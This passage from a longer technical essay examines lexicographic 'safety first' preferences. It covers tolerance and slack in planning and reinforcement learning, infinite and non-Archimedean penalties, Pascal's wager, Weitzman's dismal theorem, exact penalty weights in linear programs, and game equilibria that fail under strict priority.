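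However, the theorem assumes that every number has a discount factor below 1, and the factor for safety is exactly 1. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover the safety problem that motivates the paper. The conclusion still holds for that problem if payoffs are discounted. Suppose the agent always picks an action that keeps the lowest achievable chance of eventual failure unchanged on average. That chance equals 1 once failure has happened, so the probability of having failed by any date can't exceed the lowest achievable chance at the start. The policy therefore achieves the minimum without discounting safety, and the rest of the proof still holds.

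This repair would not work if the first priority were to reach a goal, because an agent could keep the goal within reach forever without getting there.

### How often payoffs decide anything

If safety varies over a continuous range, two strategies picked at random are almost never exactly equally safe, so a lexicographic ordering ranks nearly every pair by safety alone.

Ties are more common when strategies share the same source of risk, for example if C is the same plan as A with a cheaper supplier. Ties also occur when several options carry no risk. Shakerinava and colleagues compare paths to a target that lies beyond an unsafe region, where risk is the portion of the path inside the region. Every path around the region has zero risk, so the lexicographic rule picks the shortest of them.

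People usually have to estimate safety, and estimates rarely tie even when the true values do. Suppose an analyst simulates A and B many times and counts the failures. The gap of 0.001 reaches two standard errors after about 83,000 runs of each strategy, and a gap of one in a million would take about 80 billion. No number of runs can establish that two strategies are exactly tied.

*VNM expected utility theory*, a LessWrong post, argues that someone with a strictly secondary concern should act on it only when they know they can't tell the options apart on the primary one, and should otherwise "keep thinking". Its example is a person with seconds left to bid in one of two online auctions for socks, who has no time to work out which colour would do more for their chances of immortality. The post concludes that applying ordinary expected utility to the primary concern alone gives the same answer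 in all but rare cases. That is reassuring if the primary concern already includes most of what the person values. But if it is only the probability of avoiding failure, the person will almost always ignore payoffs.

### Ignoring small differences in safety

An obvious repair is to let payoffs decide whenever two safety levels differ by less than some threshold, such as 0.001. But this can produce a cycle. Take

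- X = (0.9900, 0)
- Y = (0.9894, 1)
- Z = (0.9888, 2)

X and Y differ in safety by 0.0006, which is below the threshold, so Y wins on payoff. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X and Z differ by 0.0012, so X beats Z on safety. No score can represent this ranking, and neither can a list of scores, because both always produce transitive rankings.

If the available strategies continue in the same pattern and a person following the rule sees only the next strategy at each step, a hundred swaps like the first two would lower safety from 0.99 to 0.93, though no single swap would seem to matter.

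The psychologist Amos Tversky described rules of this kind in 1969 and called them lexicographic semiorders. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) generalises them into a model of boundedly rational choice. Some people may therefore choose this way, although the cycle makes the rule a poor guide to how people should choose.

Fixed bands avoid the cycle. Suppose each band is 0.001 wide, so that all safety levels from 0.990 up to but not including 0.991 count as equal. A strategy in a higher band always ranks higher, and payoff breaks ties within a band. X, Y and Z fall into three different bands, so X ranks first and Z last.

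This ranking is complete and transitive. There are only finitely many bands, so a single score like the one for stepped safety levels can represent it.

But tiny differences in safety become decisive at the edges of the bands. C, with safety 0.990 and payoff 12, beats a strategy with safety 0.989999 and a payoff of one million. C also beats a strategy with safety 0.9909 and a payoff of 10, even though the safety gap is 900 times larger and favors the other strategy.

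Bands also violate independence. C beats the strategy with safety 0.9909, but the ranking reverses when each is mixed equally with a third strategy whose safety is 0.9895 and whose payoff is zero. C's mixture then has safety 0.98975 and the other mixture has 0.9902, so C's mixture falls in a lower band and loses.

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a variant in which the user sets a threshold for each objective except the last, and values above the threshold count as equal to it. Below the threshold, safety still has strict priority, so payoffs matter only in exact ties.

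### Slack in planning and learning

Engineers who design planning algorithms often use slack instead. The planner finds the highest achievable safety level, keeps every strategy whose safety is within a fixed distance (the slack) of that level, and picks the one with the highest payoff. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, introduced slack into lexicographic decision processes because they found a strict order too rigid when a minimal risk could greatly improve the payoff. Their model also lets the order of priorities change with the situation. In their example of a car that drives itself on some roads, a tired driver strictly prefers those roads, while an alert driver puts travel time first and may accept a small delay to drive less.

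With a slack of 0.001, X, Y and Z lead to the following choices.

| Rule | X or Y | Y or Z | X or Z | All three available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | X | Y | X | X |
| Ignore gaps below 0.001 | Y | Z | X | No best option |
| Bands of 0.001 | X | Y | X | X |
| Slack of 0.001 | Y | Z | X | Y |

With only two options, slack gives the same answers as ignoring small gaps. With all three, it rules out Z, which is 0.0012 less safe than X, and picks Y. Slack always selects something, but the choice depends on what else is available. If X is removed, the planner switches from Y to Z, even though it wasn't going to choose X.

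In problems with many steps, the planner also has to divide the slack between them. To keep the total loss below δ, Wray and colleagues allow a loss of (1 − γ)δ at each step, where γ is the discount factor. The discounted losses then add up to at most

(1 − γ)δ × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ

If δ is 0.001 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, each step gets a slack of 0.00001. But the probability of never failing is calculated with γ = 1, so the formula gives each step no slack. A planner that measures safety this way has to divide the slack differently, for example equally over a fixed number of steps.

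Slack can also make randomising worthwhile. Suppose C and B are the only options and the slack is 0.0003. B is 0.001 less safe than C, so the planner can't choose it outright. But playing B with probability 0.3 lowers safety by exactly 0.0003 and raises the expected payoff from 12 to 308.4. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, show the same effect in an example with two routes to a goal. Slack turns the task into a series of constrained problems, so a deterministic best policy is no longer guaranteed. They add that the 2015 method of dividing slack between steps can give results arbitrarily worse than the best policy, because it rules out too many actions.

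Learning algorithms also need some tolerance, because they estimate the value of each action from experience, and two actions that are truly tied will usually have slightly different estimates. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) keep all actions whose estimated value for the first reward is within a tolerance τ of the best, then compare these on the second reward. They prove that the method converges to a lexicographically best policy if, among other conditions, τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions.

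Read literally, this condition rules out the cases where the second reward matters. If two actions tie exactly, the smallest gap is zero, and no positive τ is below it. The condition makes more sense if it refers to the smallest nonzero gap. Even then, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, we generally can't know that gap in advance.

For an arbitrary τ, the eventual loss on the first reward is provably at most τ/(1 − γ). With τ at 0.001 and γ at 0.99, the bound is 0.1, which would be a large loss if the first reward measured the probability of survival. The guarantees also apply only to the final policy, not to the algorithm's behaviour while learning.

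More recent methods have made the tolerance easier to manage. *LPPG-RL* (2025) criticizes earlier algorithms for making users set thresholds to suit each reward's scale, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. Instead, it adjusts the policy in small steps, using projections to find directions that improve a lower-priority objective without worsening a higher-priority one. Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, bound how much reward an algorithm loses while it learns. The bound for the second objective includes a factor of 1 + λ, where λ measures the trade-off between conflicting objectives, so the guarantee weakens as the conflict grows.

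*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) still uses a small tolerance, but its first criterion produces ties more readily. It minimises the expected value of the highest cost along a route before considering costs that add up. Two routes with the same expected highest cost tie on this criterion even if their other costs differ, so the lower-priority costs decide between routes more often.

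## Infinite penalties for failure

A lexicographic ordering needs two numbers for each strategy. Doing the same with one score would require an infinite penalty for failure, because every finite penalty is too small for some pairs of strategies. If the penalty is ordinary infinity, all risky strategies tie. A number system with infinite numbers of different sizes removes the ties and reproduces strict priority exactly, but the score is then no longer a real number.

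### Why risky strategies tie

Give failure a utility of −∞. A strategy with safety level s and payoff u then has an expected utility of

u + (1 − s) × (−∞)

If s is below 1, the score is −∞ whatever the payoff. A 1% risk of failure therefore scores the same as a 99% risk, and A, B and C all tie. If s is 1, the score is u, by the usual convention that zero times infinity is zero, so it ranks perfectly safe strategies by payoff.

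This score never ranks a riskier strategy above a safer one. But strict priority requires the safer one to score higher, and any two strategies that carry some risk tie at −∞, even if one is safer. The score also violates independence. A guaranteed payoff of 12 beats a guaranteed payoff of 10, but if each is mixed with a one-in-a-million chance of A, both are worth −∞.

Someone who follows the resulting advice would give up any finite payoff to cut a risk from one in a billion to zero, but would give up nothing to cut it from one in ten to one in a billion.

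If payoffs are never negative, replacing a score of −∞ with −1 gives the same ranking. The infinite penalty therefore amounts to a real-valued score that jumps at s = 1, the only safety level at which payoffs count.

### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument for believing in God uses the same arithmetic. He argues that if God exists, believers gain salvation, which has infinite utility. Any positive probability of God's existence multiplied by infinity is infinite, so believing has infinite expected utility. Not believing has only finite expected utility, so Pascal concludes that a rational person should believe.

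Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, argues that Pascal's conclusion doesn't follow even if every premise is true. Suppose someone tosses a coin and tries to believe in God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected utility as belief. The same is true if they try to believe only if a lottery ticket wins. Almost anything a person does leaves some chance that they will end up believing, so almost every action has the same infinite expected utility.

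By the mirror image of this argument, an infinite penalty for failure is useless to anyone who is never quite certain that a strategy is safe. For them, no strategy has a safety level of exactly 1, so all strategies tie at −∞.

Hájek credits George Schlesinger with one repair, which is to break ties by choosing the action most likely to win the prize. The equivalent rule for failure would rank A above B because A is safer. But A and C would still tie, because they are equally safe and the infinite penalty keeps their payoffs from affecting their scores.

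Hájek sets two requirements for a better version of the wager. Salvation must override all other considerations, and a higher chance of salvation must have a higher expected value. Two of his four proposals use only real numbers. In one, salvation is worth 1 unit per period forever, while earthly rewards last for a finite time. The long-run average per period is then 1 with salvation and 0 without it, so an action's expected value is the probability that it leads to salvation. This meets both requirements but ignores earthly payoffs, as a continuous score that puts safety first must. In the other, salvation has a finite value large enough to persuade the most sceptical of the finitely many people who give God's existence a positive, non-infinitesimal probability.

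### The dismal theorem

Expected losses can be infinite even if every possible outcome has a finite utility. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) describes a model with two periods, the present and a future roughly two centuries away. Consumption today is 1, and future consumption, C, is uncertain because of damage from climate change. Weitzman uses the model to work out how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. The answer depends on expected marginal utility, the average value of that extra unit. The unit's value is very high if people are then close to starvation.

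Let Y be the logarithm of C. With a typical degree of risk aversion, marginal utility is 1/C², so it rises by a factor of about 485 million as Y falls from −10 to −20. If Y follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a known standard deviation of 1, its probability density falls by a factor of more than 10⁶⁵ over the same range, so extreme outcomes contribute almost nothing to average marginal utility.

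But people have to estimate the standard deviation from limited data, and allowing for this uncertainty makes the tail of the distribution "fat". The density then falls only as a power of the distance from the centre. If the power is 10, going from −10 to −20 divides the density by only about 1,000. More data raises the power, but far enough out marginal utility still grows faster than the density shrinks, so the average is infinite. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem. It relies on four conditions:

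- The spread of the distribution is unknown, and the prior beliefs about it give large spreads a probability that falls only as a power of their size.
- The amount of data is finite.
- Relative risk aversion, which measures how sharply marginal utility rises as consumption falls, stays above some positive number.
- No prior knowledge limits the possible damage.

Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption based on the value society places on avoiding its own destruction. If that value is 100 times consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, about 0.1%. He proves that as this value grows without limit, so does the amount people should give up.

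In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the economist Nordhaus (2010) replies that these conditions are very restrictive. Fat tails alone are not enough. Suppose the density of consumption near zero is proportional to cᵏ, and marginal utility is 1/cᵅ. Expected marginal utility is then finite if α is less than k + 1, so when α = 2, it is finite for k = 1.5 but infinite for k = 0.5. Nordhaus's own example of a finite case has α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, which is on the boundary, where expected utility is finite but expected marginal utility is infinite. Nordhaus acknowledges that his example gives consumption itself a fat tail, whereas Weitzman's model makes the stronger assumption that the logarithm of consumption has one.

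Nordhaus also objects to letting utility fall to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of it hitting Earth were one in 10 to the power of a million. He would give near-zero consumption an extremely low but finite utility.

His other main objection is that the theorem includes no policies. If no policy could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, those strikes would make expected utility infinitely negative under every policy without giving any reason to prefer one policy to another. A best policy may still exist when every policy's expected utility is −∞, but finding it requires comparing the policies' effects directly. Nordhaus concludes that the theorem is a useful warning, but that nobody has yet shown that its conditions hold for climate change.

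Weitzman had already answered an earlier critique, Nordhaus's *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He points out that Nordhaus's climate models use the same family of utility functions that Nordhaus criticises, and argues that if the choice of function can change the results so much, Nordhaus's own recommendations are fragile too. A cap on losses removes the infinity, but the answer may then depend heavily on where the cap is, so the dispute becomes one about the size of a finite penalty.

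### A penalty greater than every real number

The ties arise because ordinary infinity absorbs everything. Half of it is the same as all of it, and adding 12 makes no difference. Suppose instead that H is greater than every real number but otherwise obeys the usual rules of arithmetic, so that H/2 is less than H and H + 12 is greater. The penalty score becomes

u − H(1 − s)

| Strategy | Failure worth −∞ | Failure worth −H |
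|---|---|---|
| A (0.990, 10) | −∞ | 10 − 0.010H |
| B (0.989, 1000) | −∞ | 1000 − 0.011H |
| C (0.990, 12) | −∞ | 12 − 0.010H |

C beats A by 2. A beats B by 0.001H − 990, which is positive because H is greater than 990,000. The same reasoning covers every pair. The score of (s, u) minus the score of (t, u′) is

(u − u′) + H(s − t)

If s is greater than t, then H exceeds the real number (u′ − u)/(s − t), so the safer strategy scores higher. If s equals t, the payoffs decide the order. The score therefore reproduces the lexicographic order. It is also an expected utility, with failure worth −H, so it satisfies independence.

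Hájek repairs the wager in the same way, using the mathematician John Conway's surreal numbers. Their first infinite number, ω, is greater than 0, 1, 2 and so on. If salvation is worth ω, tossing a coin to decide whether to believe is worth about half as much as simply believing.

### Hyperreals and Hammond's smaller field

The best-known system with numbers like H is the hyperreals. Each hyperreal comes from an infinite sequence of real numbers. The sequence 5, 5, 5, … stands for 5, and 1, 2, 3, … can stand for H. The second sequence is greater than the first at all but five positions, so H is greater than 5. H is greater than every other real number for the same reason.

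Other comparisons are harder. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … is greater than 0, 1, 0, 1, … at odd positions and smaller at even ones, so a rule has to determine which positions count. The axiom of choice, an assumption of standard set theory, guarantees that a suitable rule exists but doesn't supply one. Hammond (1997), in *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games*, finds such rules too strange for decision theory because, however large k is, some set containing only every kth position must outweigh all the other positions combined.

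Hammond proposes a much smaller system. It starts with the real numbers and one infinitesimal, ε, a positive number smaller than every positive real. It then adds only the numbers that ordinary arithmetic requires, the ratios of polynomials in ε. Two of these numbers are easy to compare because the sign of their difference depends on its lowest power of ε. Setting H = 1/ε gives the infinite penalty. Mathematicians call such systems non-Archimedean because no finite number of copies of ε adds up to 1.

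The ranking needs only expressions of the form a + bH, which are lexicographic pairs in another notation. Hammond's system adds division, which allows probabilities to be infinitesimal. He keeps utilities real and uses infinitesimal probabilities for moves that players in a game aren't expected to make, so that the other players can still work out how to respond to them.

Infinitesimal probabilities also restore the continuity axiom. No gamble between C and B with an ordinary probability is exactly as good as A. But suppose the chance of B is q. The gamble then scores 2 − q(0.001H − 988) more than A, which is zero if

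q = 2/(0.001H − 988)

This is roughly 2,000/H, a positive infinitesimal. With that chance of B, the gamble ties with A despite being very slightly less safe, and with half that chance it beats A. Strict priority therefore fails for infinitesimal differences in safety, because an infinitesimal risk multiplied by an infinite penalty can be an ordinary finite amount. A lexicographic pair would still put A first. Hájek notes the same difference in the wager, where a probability of 1/ω cancels a reward of ω.

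### Many scores for the same ranking

Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, proves that the lexicographic order of the plane has uncountably many scores of this kind. For safety and payoff, they are

s + εu

where ε can be any positive infinitesimal. Multiplying by H = 1/ε and then subtracting H gives u − H(1 − s). With n criteria, the score is the first criterion plus ε times the second, ε² times the third and so on. Rizza also gives a construction that avoids the axiom of choice. Some numbers in that system can't be compared with each other, but the scores always can.

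These scores don't contradict Debreu's argument, because they aren't real numbers. They also aren't continuous in the usual sense, although Rizza describes his as continuous. For example, strategies as safe as A with payoffs of 10 + 1/n approach A as n grows, but their scores, u − H(1 − s), always exceed A's by 1/n, which never falls below the infinitesimal 1/H. The scores therefore don't approach A's in the larger system. Hammond makes the general point that in his own system, a sequence of real numbers converges only if it eventually stops changing.

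When there is only one kind of failure and s and u are real, the choice of H does not affect the ranking, so H, 2H and H² all give the same one. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* therefore lets the value of an overriding outcome be any infinite number I, and uses I², I³ and so on for outcomes at higher levels.

The choice of penalty does matter when there are two kinds of failure. If the penalties are H and 2H, a 1% risk of the second failure is about as bad as a 2% risk of the first, but if they are H and H², any ordinary risk of the second outweighs every risk of the first. Someone therefore has to judge how bad the failures are relative to each other. If probabilities can be infinitesimal, the size of the penalty matters even with one kind of failure. A 1/H risk of failure lowers a strategy's score by 1 if the penalty is H, but by an infinite amount if the penalty is H².

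### Lotteries with infinitely many outcomes

Infinite sums that converge in the real numbers can fail to converge in these systems. For example, the partial sums of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never get within 1/H of 1. To find an expected value over infinitely many outcomes, one therefore has to calculate the expected safety and payoff separately, as real numbers, before combining them into one score.

*Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell, 2020) extends independence, a condition on reasonable preferences, to lotteries with infinitely many possible prizes. Under this stronger principle, replacing every prize with a better one must improve the lottery.

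When payoffs are unbounded, ranking lotteries by expected payoff can violate the principle that replacing every prize with something better improves a lottery, even without any risk of failure. The St. Petersburg game pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite, and someone who ranks by expected payoff prefers the game to any of its prizes. If every prize is replaced with a ticket to play the same game, the principle implies that the new lottery is better than the original. But the two lotteries are the same, because every outcome of the new one is a ticket to the original game.

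An endless series of ever worse failures leads to the same contradiction. Suppose the failures have penalties H, H², H³ and so on, and a lottery gives the kth failure a probability of 1/2ᵏ. The lottery is worse than any single failure in it, because it always includes some chance of a failure that is infinitely worse. Replacing every failure with a ticket for the same lottery should therefore make the lottery worse, but again this leaves the probability of each failure unchanged.

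Russell proves that preferences satisfy the stronger principle exactly when an ordered list of bounded utility functions represents them. The list can be infinite, but if two lotteries differ on any of its functions, there must be a first function on which they differ. This condition allows the endless list of disasters from the section on lexicographic orderings, because that list begins with the worst disaster.

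The principle also allows a single infinitely bad failure, as long as ordinary payoffs are bounded, for example by replacing u with u/(1 + u) before taking the average. Russell's result therefore shows that the principle rules out finite utilities that grow without limit, such as those in the St. Petersburg game or in Weitzman's model without a floor on consumption, but not the infinite gap between failure and everything else that strict priority requires.

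## Penalties that grow without limit

Any fixed penalty is too small for some pairs of strategies, and an infinite one takes the score outside the real numbers. A compromise is to use a sequence of real-valued scores, u − M(1 − s), in which the penalty M grows without bound, and to treat strict priority for safety as the limit of the sequence.

Whether a growing penalty M reproduces strict priority in the limit depends on what has to converge. For any two strategies, a large enough M puts them in the right order. With two criteria, the best choice normally approaches the lexicographically best strategy, and in many problems it reaches that strategy at a finite penalty. In games, however, the equilibria can converge to a strategy profile that is not an equilibrium under strict priority.

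### Rankings

A safer strategy outranks a riskier one once the penalty M exceeds their payoff gap divided by their safety gap. If two strategies are equally safe, payoffs decide between them at every M. So each pair is in the right order once M is large enough, which mathematicians call pointwise convergence.

Uniform convergence is stricter because a single M must be large enough for every pair at once. Such an M exists for any finite list of strategies. For example, any M above 990,000 works for A (0.990, 10), B (0.989, 1000) and C (0.990, 12).

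If safety varies continuously, the score misranks some pairs of strategies at every M, but these mistakes become rarer as M grows. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1,000, the score can misrank two strategies only when their safety differs by less than 1,000/M. Suppose we pick two strategies at random, with safety spread evenly from 0 to 1, payoff spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, and the two independent of each other. The chance that the score misranks them is about 1,000/(3M), or one in 3,000 when M is a million.

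The rankings converge to the lexicographic order, but the scores do not converge to a score that represents it. The score of any risky strategy falls without limit as M grows. Dividing by M keeps the numbers finite without changing the ranking:

u/M − (1 − s)

As M grows, this approaches s − 1, which does not depend on payoffs. C's lead over A is 2/M, which is positive for every finite M but zero in the limit.

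Finiteness matters just as much when the priorities concern beliefs instead of payoffs. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, consider people who have a primary theory of what will happen and use a secondary theory only to break ties. They prove that for any finite set of options, ordinary probabilities lead to the same preferences if they give the secondary theory a small enough weight.

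For example, suppose someone's primary theory is that a coin will land heads, and their secondary theory is that it will land tails. They can choose between three bets:

- X pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails.
- Y pays 1 on heads and 5 on tails.
- Z pays 2 on heads and nothing on tails.

The primary theory ranks Z first, and the secondary theory ranks Y above X. If tails has an ordinary probability r, then X, Y and Z are worth 1 − r, 1 + 4r and 2 − 2r. These values give the same ranking whenever r is positive and below 1/6. Here r corresponds to 1/M. If the person could also choose bets that pay 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 and so on for heads and nothing for tails, no single positive r would rank all of them above Y.

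### Best choices

Choosing the best strategy requires much less than ranking them all. Suppose the decision-maker can pick any risk r between 0 and 0.5, and a strategy with risk r has a payoff of r. Strict priority selects r = 0, which pays nothing. The penalty score is

r − Mr = (1 − M)r

For any M above 1, this is highest at r = 0. A finite penalty therefore gives exactly the right choice, and in this simple case it also ranks every pair of strategies correctly.

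Now suppose the payoff is the square root of r. The score √r − Mr has a slope of 1/(2√r) − M, which is zero when

r = 1/(4M²)

| M | Best risk if the payoff is r | Best risk if the payoff is √r | Payoff at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.000025 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.00000025 | 0.0005 |

When the payoff is √r, the best level of risk r approaches zero as the penalty per unit of risk, M, grows, but never reaches it. The payoff per unit of risk is 1/√r, which grows without limit as r shrinks, so any positive risk below 1/M² adds more to the score than the penalty subtracts. If the payoff were r instead, each unit of risk would add only 1, and any M above 1 would make zero risk the best choice.

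Optimisation theorists call a penalty exact if some finite value of it gives the solution of the original constrained problem. In *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions*, Dolgopolik (2018) proves a general condition based on the ratio of the gain from breaking the constraint to the size of the violation. The penalty is locally exact if and only if this ratio stays bounded near the constrained solution as the violation shrinks to zero. The smallest sufficient penalty is the ratio's limiting upper bound, or zero if that bound is negative. In the two examples, the violation is r. The ratio is 1 in the first, so M has to exceed 1, and unbounded in the second, so no M is enough.

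Dolgopolik's condition is local, so it covers only alternatives near the solution. Suppose a strategy with risk r has payoff r, for r up to 0.1, and one further strategy has a risk of 0.5 and a payoff of 50. A penalty of 2 per unit of risk makes r = 0 score higher than every other risk up to 0.1, but the further strategy still scores 49. The penalty must exceed 100 for r = 0 to score higher than that strategy too.

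The form of the penalty also matters. If a strategy with risk r has payoff r and the penalty is Mr² instead of Mr, the best risk is 1/(2M), or 0.05 at M = 10. The penalty is no longer exact, because squaring means that a small first amount of risk adds almost no penalty. Dolgopolik observes that smooth penalties are usually not exact, because they are flat where the violation is zero.

Even without exactness, the best choices converge to the lexicographic optimum as the penalty grows if the available combinations of safety and payoff form a closed and bounded set. Let X be the lexicographically best strategy, and let Y be the best choice at penalty M. Y scores at least as high as X but is no safer, so its payoff must be at least as high as X's. Its extra risk is at most the payoff gap divided by M, which shrinks to zero. Any limit of these choices is therefore as safe as X and pays at least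 as much, so it is lexicographically best too.

The set has to be closed. Suppose a strategy with no risk has a payoff of 0, and a strategy with any positive risk has a payoff of 1. With a penalty of M per unit of risk, a strategy with a risk of 1/M² scores 1 − 1/M. As M grows, its risk approaches zero but its payoff stays at 1, while the lexicographically best strategy has a payoff of 0. No strategy is best at any M, because halving a positive risk always improves the score.

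### Finite penalties in linear problems

Linear programming is one broad class of problems where finite penalties are enough. A linear program optimises a weighted sum of quantities, such as how much to produce on each machine, subject to linear constraints. In *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983), Sherali and Soyster prove that for every linear problem with lexicographic objectives, finite weights exist for which the weighted sum of the objectives has exactly the same best solutions. Sherali examined how to characterise and compute such weights in *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (1982).

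When the feasible set is bounded, linear constraints enclose a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and a linear score always reaches its maximum at a corner. Because the number of corners is finite, a large enough penalty ranks them all correctly and so selects the right solution. This is why any penalty above 988,000 put C first among all the mixtures of A, B and C. The square-root example has a curved boundary, and the best point can keep moving along it as M rises.

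But the corners move when a production target or a budget changes, so a penalty calculated from them may no longer be large enough. Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, give weights that work whatever the targets are, whereas the earlier weights depended on them. If all coefficients are whole numbers, their method multiplies each objective by N times the weight of the next one down, where N is at least

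3 × Δ × c

Here Δ is the largest absolute value of the determinant of any square submatrix of the constraint matrix. The constant c is the largest sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in any one objective.

Suppose a factory must make at least b batches on two machines and wants to minimise risk first and cost second. Each batch adds 2 units of risk and costs 1 on the first machine, and adds 1 unit of risk and costs 40 on the second. Putting risk strictly first means making every batch on the second machine. Here Δ is 1 and c is 1 + 40 = 41, so a weight of 123 on risk is enough. A batch then scores 2 × 123 + 1 = 247 on the first machine and 123 + 40 = 163 on the second, where lower is better. Any weight above 39 would work, so the formula gives a larger weight than necessary, but it holds for every b.

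The proof uses whole-number steps in place of small safety gaps. Any solution that is not lexicographically best can be improved by moving in a direction whose entries are whole numbers no larger than Δ. One step in this direction changes each objective by a whole number. The first objective to change improves by at least 1, and no later objective changes by more than N/3. Since each objective has N times the weight of the next, the improvement outweighs any losses. Sugishita and Carvalho prove a similar result for problems whose variables must be whole numbers, but N must then also be multiplied by the number of variables.

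These weights can be too large to use. With ten objectives and N = 123, the first weight is 123⁹, or about 6 × 10¹⁸. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so rounding would erase the last objective's contribution.

Fewer results are available for nonlinear problems. Zarepisheh and Khorram (2011), in *On the transformation of lexicographic nonlinear multiobjective programs to single objective programs*, note that earlier work on such conversions covered only linear problems and finite sets of options, and they address the nonlinear case.

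Even in a linear problem, every finite penalty can fail if there are two decision-makers. Sugishita and Carvalho give an example with a leader, who chooses a number x, and a follower, who responds with the smallest number y that is at least x and at least −1. The leader wants x to be as low as possible, but y must not be negative, so the best choice is x = 0.

If we replace the constraint with a penalty of M for each unit by which y falls below zero, the total penalty never exceeds M, however low x is, because the follower never goes below −1. The leader can therefore gain without limit by lowering x, whatever finite value M takes. An earlier theorem did not account for this possibility. Sugishita and Carvalho show that a finite penalty is enough if the original problem has a solution and the penalised problem does not allow unlimited gains.

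A single decision-maker faces the same difficulty if the payoffs of strategies with a risk of 0.5 have no upper limit. The penalty on each strategy is M/2, so a high enough payoff always outweighs it.

### Equilibria in games

In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. With ordinary payoffs, every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if the players can randomise. Thrall, whose work on lexicographic games appeared alongside Hausner's theorem, concluded that utilities without the Archimedean axiom were perfectly satisfactory for game theory, and later authors repeated his conclusion.

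Fishburn's *On the Foundations of Game Theory* shows that the conclusion is wrong, using games for two players who each have two actions. In one of them, a version of matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose the row player also gets a bonus of 1 for choosing heads, but cares about the bonus only when two strategies have the same expected winnings. The column player has the opposite preferences but can't affect the bonus.

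| Column player's chance of heads | Row player's best reply | Column player's best reply to that |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | Heads | Always tails |
| Exactly 1/2 | Heads, for the bonus | Always tails |
| Below 1/2 | Tails | Always heads |

In every row of the table, the column player wants to switch away from the strategy in the first column, so the game has no equilibrium.

Now replace the lexicographic preferences with a score of M times the winnings plus the bonus. If the column player chooses heads with probability q, the row player's scores are

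- heads: M(2q − 1) + 1
- tails: M(1 − 2q)

The row player is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which requires

q = 1/2 − 1/(4M)

The column player is willing to randomise only if the row player chooses heads exactly half the time. In equilibrium, the column player chooses heads with probability 0.475 when M is 10, 0.4975 when M is 100 and 0.49975 when M is 1,000. For any M above 1/2, this pair of strategies is the only equilibrium.

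As M grows, the equilibria converge to both players choosing heads half the time. But at that limit, a row player with the lexicographic preferences would switch to heads for the bonus. At every finite M, choosing heads lowers the row player's expected winnings by 1/M. The score multiplies this loss by M, which cancels the bonus of 1. In the limit, choosing heads no longer lowers expected winnings, so nothing offsets the bonus.

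(Fishburn's own version pays the row player 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the expected winnings are simply the probability of a match. The column player's chance of heads is then 1/2 − 1/(2M), with the same limit.)

The limit still has one usual property of an equilibrium, in that each player's strategy gives them the best result they can guarantee. By choosing heads half the time, the row player guarantees expected winnings of 0 and a bonus of 1/2. By doing the same, the column player holds the row player's winnings to 0, but can't hold the bonus below 1. In an ordinary zero-sum game the two guarantees are equal, and here both are worth 1/2 at every finite M above 1/2, but under strict priority they differ by half a bonus.

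A second example from Fishburn is worse because one player has no best guarantee. Each cell lists the row player's first-priority payoff and then the second-priority one, and the column player wants to minimise them in that order.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Bottom | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

If the row player chooses top with any positive probability a, the column player has to choose right, because left would give the row player some first-priority payoff. The row player then gets (0, 1 − a), which improves as a gets smaller. But if a is zero, left no longer gives the row player any first-priority payoff, so the column player chooses it and the row player gets (0, 0).

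With a weight of M on the first payoff, the row player gets the best guarantee by playing top with probability a = 1/(M + 1). When M is 99, the row player plays top 1% of the time, which guarantees a score of 0.99. As M grows, a approaches zero, and the limiting strategy, which never plays top, guarantees nothing.

### When an equilibrium survives

Lahiri (2026), in *Pair-valued bi-matrix games and lexicographic equilibrium strategy profiles*, gives an exact test for whether a pair of strategies is a lexicographic equilibrium. The pair must be an equilibrium for the first-priority payoffs alone, and neither player can have another action that does equally well on the first priority and better on the second.

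Under the first-priority payoffs, matching pennies has only one equilibrium, in which both players choose heads half the time. The row player's two actions do equally well there, so the bonus decides between them and the test fails. Lahiri puts the bonus on tails in the same game and finds no equilibrium for the same reason.

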